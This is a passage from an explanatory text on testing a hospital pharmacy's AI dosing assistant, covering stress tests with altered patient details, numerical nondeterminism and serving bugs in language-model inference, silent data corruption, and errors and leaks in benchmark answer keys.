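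The proof generalises this example. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores are a linear function of the input. If we keep scaling up an input, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the scale, and softmax pushes the top probability towards 100%. This happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the region. Changing the temperature does not prevent this, because the gap still grows when divided by a fixed number.

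The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because brightness values have a maximum. Experiments still found high confidence on images that fit none of a classifier's classes. A classifier for ten kinds of object had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test photographs, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise. Equal confidence in all ten classes would be 10% each. Confidence fell further in a classifier for handwritten digits, from 99.1% on digits to 46.3% on noise.

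The theorem does not cover language models' usual inputs either, because these are tokens from a fixed vocabulary and cannot be scaled up. Familiar tokens can still form an unfamiliar word. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real drug endings to invented stems. Models often treated "dimicillin" as an antibiotic because "-cillin" is the ending of penicillin-type drugs. They were more cautious about "dimiglimto", which has no real drug ending.

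Mo and colleagues measured how much a model relies on the ending by comparing the probabilities it gives to the right definition:

affix score = (p(real ending only) − p(neither part real)) / (p(real name) − p(neither part real))

If a model gives the definition of ampicillin a probability of 80% for "ampicillin", 60% for "dimicillin", which keeps the ending, and 20% for "dimiglimto", which does not, the ending accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points between the highest and lowest. The score is therefore 0.67, meaning that about two-thirds of what the model seems to know about the drug comes from the ending alone. Of 653 real drugs, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, depended mainly on the ending for 206 and on the whole name for 157. It favoured the right definition about equally often in both groups (92.8% and 93.2%), so a quiz about definitions would not distinguish the two groups. The ending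 of a drug's name is a good guide to its class, but it does not determine the dose or prove that the drug exists.

### Testing what the answers depend on

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to check a behaviour that the ordinary test leaves open. The simplest needs no new questions, only a breakdown of the existing results by subgroup. Suppose the pharmacy's 1,000 questions include 100 about children:

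| Patients | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 800 | 60 | 40 | 7% |
| Children | 50 | 40 | 10 | 44% |
| All | 850 | 100 | 50 | 11% |

The overall figure hides a serious problem with children's doses. Differences between small groups can also arise by chance. When D'Amour and colleagues compared ten identically trained skin classifiers, accuracy on some skin types varied more between classifiers than overall accuracy did. Random variation could explain the spread for most of those types, but probably not for one. Breaking results down by group only helps if someone has recorded the relevant feature. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images to discover that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with inverted colours.

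To check for distribution shift, the pharmacy should next test the assistant on questions from another hospital or from a later date, such as after a change in the hospital's list of approved medicines. A lower score is a warning, but it may be due to harder questions or different marking. A steady score is reassuring only about shortcuts that the two sets of questions do not share, as the chest drain example shows.

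The remaining checks alter individual questions. For example, a question might ask how much medicine to give a 20 kg child when the dose is 15 mg per kilogram. The right answer is 300 mg.

| Change to the question | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Delete the weight | Ask for the weight, or abstain |
| Write "20 kilograms", or name a different ward | 300 mg, as before |
| Change the weight to 10 kg | 150 mg |
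| Replace the medicine with one dosed at 10 mg per kilogram | 200 mg |
| Replace the medicine's name with an invented one | Say that it does not know this medicine |

If the assistant still answers "300 mg" when the patient's weight is removed from the question, it got the number from somewhere else, perhaps from a typical child's dose. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) runs each question with the picture and text, the picture only, the text only, and only the answer options. The pharmacy could similarly remove the weight, the age and the kidney function one at a time. It should not tell the assistant that something is missing, because Asadi and colleagues found that models scored markedly lower when told to guess without the picture than when the picture was removed without comment.

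Models differ greatly in how often they detect that a question lacks necessary information. Kousar and colleagues included 42 questions that had no definite answer, mostly because information such as the time of the last dose was missing. GPT-4o-mini identified 9.5% of them and the newer GPT-5.6-terra 78.6%. But GPT-5.6-terra was right on only about half of the questions that did have a definite answer, so its success on the unanswerable ones may partly reflect a general tendency to withhold definite answers. The pharmacy therefore also needs to test the assistant on the complete version of each question. Giving models a sheet of drug facts improved their accuracy but could make them fail to detect missing information, which matters if the pharmacy plans to supply the assistant with reference material.

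One test is to reword a question without changing its meaning, which should not change the answer. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) tested medical and general models on reworded cases and found that stability varied widely between models and that the medical ones were not consistently more stable. Several models stayed highly confident even when their answers were unstable. Random sampling also changes answers, so the pharmacy should ask the original question several times before attributing a change to the wording. In the painkiller study, which ran each question five times without changes, an average of 80.5% to 93.6% of runs gave the model's most common answer, depending on the model.

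**Changing a detail that should matter.** A model that never changes its answer passes the previous check perfectly, so the two checks should be used together. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, combined them by replacing each X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. LLaVA-Med-7B never changed a correct answer, because it said yes to everything. Mistral-Small-4 changed 13.6% of its correct answers when it should have kept them and 15.0% when it should have changed them, so the changes had little to do with what the X-ray showed. Four systems did use the image. They changed 18–26% of their correct answers when the correct answer stayed the same and 48–60% when it reversed, so even they kept about half of the answers they should have changed. The systems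 were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the part of the image that showed the disease, so high confidence does not show that a model used the right evidence.

The test closest to the pharmacy's situation is in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote questions from published safety rules, then changed a detail such as age, pregnancy or kidney function so that a rule started or stopped applying. All 28 models did worse on the changed questions, with average accuracy falling from 63.6% to 45.1%. *MamaBench* (2026), which alters cases in maternal and child health, also found a gap of at least 16 percentage points for every model.

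Most models were worse at dropping a warning than at giving one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 62.0% of the time when a risk applied and 35.3% when it no longer did. The models' explanations often mentioned the changed detail, but their final answers kept the old warning. The pharmacy should therefore test both adding and removing a risk. For example, an assistant that halves a dose for poor kidney function must also give the full dose when kidney function is normal.

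Hou and colleagues also counted how often a model got both questions in a pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so for 48.3% of pairs. It answered 69.9% of the individual changed questions correctly, so it would get both right about 49% of the time if its errors were independent. A model that ignored the changed detail completely would never get both right, because the correct answer differs within each pair. Gemini evidently used the patient's details, but not reliably enough for a hospital.

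### What a passed stress test covers

A model that passes a stress test can handle the changes in that test but may still fail on others. Among the 50 image classifiers, those that did well on one kind of damaged photograph were not reliably better than the rest on another kind.

Hein and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tried to correct overconfidence. They trained their object classifier to give all ten classes equal probability on random noise, and its average confidence on new noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%. When they searched for small adjustments to the noise that would raise confidence, it rose to 98.5%. Training on adjusted noise reduced confidence on such noise to 11.2%. But on photographs of objects from unfamiliar classes, average confidence was 76.4%, the same as before the extra training. Similarly, an assistant that passes every test with altered patient weights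 could still ignore kidney function, so the pharmacy should record which details it has varied and for which medicines.

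## Errors in the computation itself

A model with good weights can still give a wrong answer if the computer doesn't carry out the calculation that the model's designers intended. The fault may lie in the arithmetic, in a defective chip or in the serving software, which passes users' questions to the model and returns its answers. The pharmacy should rule out such faults before anyone retrains the assistant, because retraining changes the weights and can't repair a chip or a program. If the new weights happened to compensate for a fault, the assistant could start giving wrong answers as soon as an engineer fixed that fault.

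### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most fractional numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round away the rest. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He, explains this with a format that keeps three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format can hold only 1,250. Double precision, a common format for scientific work, keeps about 16 digits, and numbers of very different sizes cause the same problem there:

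(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Near 10²⁰, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to a number that large leaves it unchanged. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in many different orders, it got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true total of zero.

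A language model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms, so their last digits depend on the order of addition. Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that finish at unpredictable times. The operations that generate text still normally add in a fixed order for a given set of requests, and a GPU that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines showed that the timing of the cores is not the usual reason the digits vary, although many people assume it is.

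A server handles several users' questions together in a batch because this is faster, and the set of questions in each batch varies. When the batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the parts. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even though their text isn't used to calculate it.

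A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the program always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other eight in "New York City", so the model was continuing two different texts from there.

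Both versions are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Small rounding differences can change the chosen token only when two tokens have almost the same score, so they could not overturn option A's four-point lead in the earlier example. But if the assistant gives "250" and "500" nearly equal scores, the number of people using the server could determine which dose a nurse reads, and the assistant would sound equally sure either way. Models that write out long reasoning are more vulnerable to these differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that tiny differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and change a model's accuracy. Changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version was enough to cause this.

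To prevent this, Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, for example, standard software might divide 1,000 stored entries into four blocks of 250 to suit the number of free cores. The new version always uses blocks of 256, with the last 232 entries in a smaller block. After the changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The fix also slowed the software. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code. A pharmacy might accept the delay, because its engineers could then reproduce any wrong answer that a nurse reported. But the fix would not correct the answer, and at temperature zero the assistant would give the same wrong dose every time.

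Rounding can also affect the weights. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another adjusts the weights, and the two may round differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch made the model's reward collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when both programs produced identical numbers, or when the researchers corrected mathematically for the difference.

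### Number formats with fewer digits

Language models rarely use double precision. A popular format called bfloat16 takes up a quarter of the space and keeps only eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. If two tokens have scores of 17.05 and 16.95, both round to 17. A softmax over the exact scores would give them probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%, but after rounding they are tied, and at temperature zero the software's rule for ties determines which one the user sees.

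Many operators compress the model's weights into even fewer bits. Cloudflare runs other developers' models on its own servers, and its *Smaller, faster, safer* describes compressing both the weights and the stored intermediate results of each conversation so that very large models fit into memory. Compression slightly changes the calculation. In the earlier three-dose example, rounding a weight of 0.2 to the nearest multiple of 0.25 makes it 0.25, which raises the probability of option B from 1.8% to 2.3%. If the weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.5 instead, it becomes 0 and the probability drops to 0.7%.

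Neither change affects which dose comes first, and a well-compressed model may lose very little accuracy. But a compressed model has different weights from the original, and D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly equal test scores can behave differently on unusual inputs. The pharmacy should therefore test the exact version it will use. If the provider later switches to a smaller number format, the 850 right answers will have come from a different model than the one in use.

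### Three bugs in Claude's serving software

Errors in serving software can distort a model's output far more than ordinary rounding does. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how such errors affected Claude, the company's family of language models, in August and September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to machines configured for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again with follow-up questions. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming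 tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Others noticed nothing, so the complaints looked contradictory.

The second bug corrupted the probabilities. On 25 August, engineers introduced a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some got obvious syntax errors in code. During such a fault, the internal probability can't be used to judge whether a token is right, because the fault affects the probability itself.

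The third bug could remove the most probable token. Before picking a token at random, Claude's software discards the unlikely ones and keeps the most probable, typically enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, ran some steps in 32 bits, so two steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

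In late August 2025, engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. If it dropped option A in the three-dose example, B and C would share all the probability, and B would rise from 1.8% to 73%. If A were the correct dose, the user would then see a wrong dose even though the model had given A a probability of 97.6%.

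This fault was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The company eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which had become fast enough to use.

Anthropic's engineers ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some outputs by hand and tried changes on small groups of users first. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer, and partly because the scores were noisy. Suppose the pharmacy had run its 1,000 questions while the first bug affected 0.8% of requests. About eight questions would have gone to the wrong server. Even if all eight answers had changed from right to wrong, the score would have fallen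 only from 85.0% to 84.2%, and a fresh sample of 1,000 equally hard questions would typically change the score by about one percentage point anyway.

User complaints were the better signal, but engineers struggled to interpret them because the symptoms differed between platforms and privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately link the rise to that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users.

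### Similar failures in 2026

A serving fault can also produce fluent text. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 answers from a model hosted by Cloudflare contained text from other customers' requests, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026). Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) traces the failure to a wrong setting that triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

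Cloudflare had set GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the memory for processing them held only 681,280. Its engineers knew about the gap and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error message. SGLang did reject them internally, but it replaced each one with a one-token placeholder and let the request continue. One group of GPUs then wrote a single page of memory, and a second group read all the pages reserved for the prompt, which included remnants of other people's requests. The customer received a normal-looking answer. Cloudflare's tests had checked only speed and whether status codes indicated success, not what the answers said.

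Security researcher Gadi Evron reported the leak. Another SGLang user had reported the bug in July, but described it as a cause of gibberish. In a hospital, the same fault could produce a plausible dose meant for somebody else's patient, and examining the model's weights would not reveal the cause.

Some faults appear mainly when a system is busy. SOURCE // NEWS's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes garbled text, repetition and rare characters in GLM-5's answers, particularly when the model handled many programming tasks at once. Testers who send one question at a time to a lightly loaded server could miss such faults.

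The software around a model can also make answers worse, even when the model and its servers work correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations, and added an instruction to keep text short. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The instruction passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop for two models. Changes to the pharmacy's instructions to its assistant could have similar effects, so the pharmacy should repeat its tests after each change.

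### Chips that return wrong numbers

A defective chip can return a wrong result without signaling an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large-scale training to hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough wear. The researchers obtained machines that had failed a cloud operator's tests because of silent data corruption. Wrong values were generally rare, but some differed from the correct ones by large factors.

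A number corrupted while a model is answering a question may spoil that answer, but one corrupted during training can enter the weights and affect every later answer. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that some faults behave like harmless rounding noise, while others cause brief jumps in the loss or permanently change the weights. They limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights by watching for suspicious changes to the weights and recomputing the latest training step when one appeared.

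Such monitoring detects large faults better than small ones. *TrainSDC* (2026) deliberately corrupted numbers during the training of two small models and counted how often its checks raised an alarm:

| Numbers corrupted at once | Detected in Llama 3.2-1B | Detected in Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.4% | 40.9% |
| 1,000 | 83.9% | 69.2% |
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 78.4% |

There was only one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. Recalculating part of the attention operation caught every fault placed in the numbers it protected, so most of the misses came from faults elsewhere. A missed fault is not necessarily harmful, since some faults have no more effect than rounding.

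### Checking a matrix product

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so a way to check a product with little computation is valuable. Freivalds' check, named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, avoids repeating the full multiplication. Repeating it would double the work, and a chip with a permanent defect may make the same mistake again.

Suppose a chip multiplies A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last entry should be 50. To test C, we choose a short list of numbers r, multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. If C is correct, multiplying C by r must give the same answer.

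With r = (1, 1), B times r is (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15). Multiplying A by this gives (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93). But C times r is (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94). The second entries differ, so C is not the product of A and B.

With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the check misses the fault, because the wrong number is in the second column of C and the zero in r removes that column from the sum. We therefore choose r at random and repeat the check with a new r each time. If each entry of r is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a single check misses any given fault at most half the time. Suppose an entry in C is wrong, and every entry of r is fixed except the one that multiplies it. Switching that entry of r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two results in that row by the size of the error, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. The probability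 that twenty independent checks all miss a fault is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while one check takes 3n². For n = 4,096, twenty checks add about 1.5% to the number of multiplications.

The check needs a tolerance in real models, because its two sides add numbers in different orders and would differ slightly even on a perfect chip. Too small a tolerance lets rounding trigger constant alarms, while too large a tolerance misses real faults. For example, a tolerance of 2% would accept 94 in place of 93. Engineers can set the tolerance by measuring the usual differences on hardware they know is sound. *TrainSDC* set its alarm threshold similarly, using fault-free training steps.

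### Checking the whole system

Even if the matrix products are correct, the answer can be wrong because the software sends the question to the wrong server or drops the best token afterwards. To check the whole system, the pharmacy can keep a fixed set of reference questions with stored outputs from a version it trusts, and rerun them after every change. If the software always adds numbers in the same order, the new outputs should match the stored ones exactly on the same hardware. Otherwise, comparing whole answers would produce false alarms, as the 80 descriptions of Feynman show. It is then better to compare the model's probabilities for each token of a fixed answer, within a tolerance, if the provider makes them available.

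The reference questions should cover the conditions in which faults appear. Cloudflare's leak affected only extremely long prompts, and Anthropic's third bug affected only certain batch sizes, so the pharmacy should include its longest prompts and run the set when the system is quiet and when it is busy. It also needs to read the answers, because a success code doesn't show whether they are correct.

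Comparing results from different hardware can reveal a fault that affects every run on one machine. The code behind Anthropic's third bug, for example, gave correct results on CPUs. Customers who can't choose the hardware can sometimes compare the same model's answers from two providers. Anthropic reports that its first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's service, and that the second did not affect outside platforms. Answers may also differ because the providers use different settings or number formats, and two providers that run the same faulty software may give the same wrong answer.

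Before retraining, the pharmacy should rerun its test on a second system that it has reason to trust. Suppose 30 of the 100 wrong answers are now right. This could be due to chance, because random sampling and rounding also change answers. The pharmacy should therefore also rerun the 850 questions that were answered correctly. If about 30 of those answers become wrong, the two systems are performing about equally well. If only two or three do, the first system probably has a fault, and engineers should look for it before changing the weights.

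If the same wrong answers appear on both systems, the computation probably didn't cause them. These checks test only whether the computer did the intended calculation. If the assistant learned an outdated dose from its training data, a chip and software that work perfectly will still return that dose, with the same high probability every time.

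## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

To discover that a dose is outdated, the pharmacy needs an answer key, a set of reference answers used to mark the assistant's outputs. Answer keys and marking also contain errors. In several well-known AI tests, many of the answers marked wrong were correct.

### Building the test

The pharmacy should first write down what the assistant is for and what harm each kind of error would do. A dose ten times too high can kill a patient, a dose that is too low can leave an infection untreated, and a needless "I don't know" means a nurse has to make a phone call. These harms determine how strict the marking must be. Rounding 275 mg up to 300 mg may be harmless for most medicines but dangerous for one whose toxic dose is only slightly above its effective dose.

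The test questions should resemble those the assistant will receive in use. A log of what nurses asked the pharmacists over the past year is a better source than a textbook, because its questions have the abbreviations, missing details and rare medicines that the assistant will have to handle. Testing the assistant on a random sample from the log shows how often it is likely to err on the wards. If the sample has too few questions about children to be informative, the pharmacy can add more, but it should report the results for the added questions separately.

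The pharmacists should write the marking rules before they see any of the assistant's answers. Suppose a nurse asks for the dose and the daily limit for the 20 kg child from the earlier example, and the answer in the key is 300 mg, at most four times a day.

| Output | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "0.3 g, up to 4 doses in 24 hours" | Right | Same dose in other units |
| "300 mg" | Partly right | Leaves out the daily limit |
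| "Probably 150 mg, but please check" | Wrong | A nurse could act on the number despite the hedge |
| "I don't know. Please ask a pharmacist." | Abstained | Names no dose |

The pharmacy's totals have no separate column for partly right answers. Counting them as wrong is the cautious choice when the missing part could lead to harm.

Two pharmacists should then answer every question without seeing each other's answers or the assistant's. If each gets 5% of the questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.25%, or two or three questions in 1,000. But they may use the same reference book and repeat its mistakes, so it helps if they consult different sources. A third pharmacist settles disagreements. The pharmacy should leave any question that still has no agreed answer out of the score but report how many there were, since the assistant may do worst on them.

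Some answers expire, for example when a regulator lowers a maximum dose. Each entry in the answer key therefore needs a source, the date when a pharmacist last confirmed it and a date for the next check. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) told reviewers of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, to date law questions with wording such as "as of 2024". This keeps the old answer correct, which suits a public test. A nurse needs today's dose, so the pharmacy should leave its questions undated and update the key. It should then re-mark the answers of earlier versions of the assistant, because otherwise a change in the key could look like a change in the assistant.

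### Errors in published answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam had nearly 1,000 expert contributors and two rounds of review, and its key still contained many errors. One reason is that a question with an exact answer went to human reviewers only if every model the organisers tried had failed it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions but almost none of the faulty ones, because a model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21% (50 in 240). Reviewers could have caught the faulty questions, but they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

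In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit used independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure for the contradicted answers.

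The organisers' own audits produced lower figures. Phan and colleagues had experts check 300 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and then checked another 300. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answer key. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%, or 25% if one expert's dissent was enough to count. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore seems to come from the rule for settling disagreements. A lone dissenter may not know of a decades-old paper that confirms the answer, but requiring several dissenters can leave a wrong answer in the key.

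In *HLE-Verified*, a team at Alibaba (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and classing 689 as uncertain. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs, and a further group of experts chose between or combined them. The revisions include corrections to explanations, which don't affect scores, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. But the answer key did contain some plain mistakes. Its answer to one medical question put the cause of a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, in the wrong part of the brainstem.

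The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on questions whose wording or answer had been revised. The calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 100. A wrong answer key makes a correct, confident answer look overconfident, so it distorts measurements of confidence as well as accuracy. The revised key may also contain errors. Experts made the final decisions, but models suggested some of the repairs, which could have introduced mistakes that models share.

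Even specialists make mistakes when solving problems they wrote themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and programming tools, solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but the organisers consulted the contributors and found subtle errors in the human solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's. The organisers had not rejected problems that models could solve, so these errors were not the result of a filter like the one in Humanity's Last Exam.

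### Rechecking only the answers marked wrong

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong biases the score upwards. Suppose the pharmacists recheck the 100 answers marked wrong and find that 20 were right. The assistant now appears to have made 80 errors. But suppose also that 17 of the 850 answers marked right match the key only because the key contains the same outdated dose. The true number of errors is then 97, so the original count of 100 was closer than the rechecked count of 80.

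The largest audit of physics tests has this limitation. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from four tests. The original graders accepted its answers to 252, which nobody rechecked, and rejected 250, which physicists reviewed:

| Test | Original grader | Faulty question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
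| HLE-Physics | Model | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | Fixed rules | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Fixed rules | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Rules and a model | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| All | | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections resulted from model errors. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, but an arithmetic slip made the answer in the key −√2 instead of 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector without giving a distance or a speed.

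Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions and tested the model again. Its score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the remaining 116. Removing 86 questions that a model always fails would raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%, so the exclusions alone could account for the whole rise. The exclusions were justified because failures on those questions were not evidence against the model. But faulty questions on which the model happened to agree with the answer key stayed in the test.

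Two further tests in the same audit suggest how much can be missed by reviewing only rejected answers. Physicists examined questions whether or not the model had failed them, and found faults in 21 of 56 questions from CritPt and 30 of the 50 in CMT-Benchmark. GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 61% on the original CMT-Benchmark, the equivalent of 30.5 questions, but only 20 questions were sound. At least a third of its accepted answers were therefore to faulty questions. Those answers may still have been right, since a model can guess an assumption that the question leaves out, but a review of rejected answers alone would not have examined them.

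The risk is smaller in *TheoPhysEval*, where most answers are long numbers, so a model's mistake is unlikely to match a mistake in the key. It is larger for doses, because there may be only four or five plausible ones. A wrong answer and a wrong key will sometimes agree by chance, and more often if both come from the same old leaflet.

To remove the bias, the pharmacy should add a random sample of the accepted answers to the rejected ones and not tell the reviewers which is which. If 170 of the 850 accepted answers go into the sample and three turn out to be wrong, the best estimate is that 15 of the 850 are wrong. At least two people should review each answer. In the physics audit, two reviewers gave the same verdict on 140 of 196 questions, and a third reviewer settled the other 56. On 34 of those 56, the first two reviewers both found the model not at fault and disagreed only about whether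 the grader or the question was. They therefore agreed about whether the model was at fault on 89% of the 196 questions.

### Leaked questions and private sets

Even with a perfect answer key, a score can be too high if some of the questions were not held out of training. Suppose 200 of the pharmacy's 1,000 questions were in the training data along with their answers. If the assistant gets all of these right but only 75% of the other 800, it will score 80% on the test but answer only about 75% of questions correctly on the wards.

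To check whether a model saw the test questions during training, a developer can search the training data for long sequences of words that also appear in the test, although this misses paraphrases. Outsiders have to test indirectly. They can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word, or compare its score on the test with its score on equally hard questions written after training ended. Changing the numbers in a question may expose a memorised answer, but a model can also fail the changed version because its method is fragile.

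Models can also find test answers through web search. Phan and colleagues looked for questions that models answered correctly with search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Chandra and colleagues could not rule out that even unpublished problems had leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve them. Hospital staff could leak the pharmacy's test in the same way, by pasting questions into a public chatbot to check the answer key.

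The usual safeguard is to keep some questions private. FutureHouse withheld 20% of LAB-Bench, its set of biology questions, to detect models that had trained on the rest. A model that has memorised the public questions should score noticeably higher on them than on the private ones.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, compared public and private scores for 86 models in October 2026. The correlation was 0.991, so models that did well on one set of questions almost always did well on the other. The correlation would not reveal leaks that raised every model's public score by the same amount. But public scores were on average 0.2 points lower than private ones, on a scale from −100 to 100, whereas leaks would have made them higher. Leaks had evidently not inflated public scores across the field by then.

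Because the comparison averages over 86 models, it could still miss a few points of inflation in one model's score. It also cannot detect a leak that affects both sets equally, and models released later may train on the public questions. Close agreement between the sets does not show that the answer key is correct either, since wrong answers in both could come from the same faulty reference work.

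Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. CritPt's official solutions are private, so Ansari and colleagues' physicists had to solve its problems themselves. Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 problems. The model scored 82.6% against the physicists' solutions on the 56 problems they reviewed, before they repaired any questions. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but they could not identify the causes more precisely without the official marks for each question. The pharmacy should keep its questions away from the assistant's developers and let independent pharmacists inspect the answer key.

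### Using a model as the grader

Pharmacists can mark 1,000 answers by hand once, but probably not after every software update. A program with fixed rules is cheap to run and consistent, but it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. For a question about the tension in a rope, PHYBench's program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key listed √6P/18, an equal quantity. Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem and the need for a model grader by rewriting problems to have numerical answers. Even then, two questions allowed more than one convention, and after the runs the organisers widened the key to accept the conventions that models had used.

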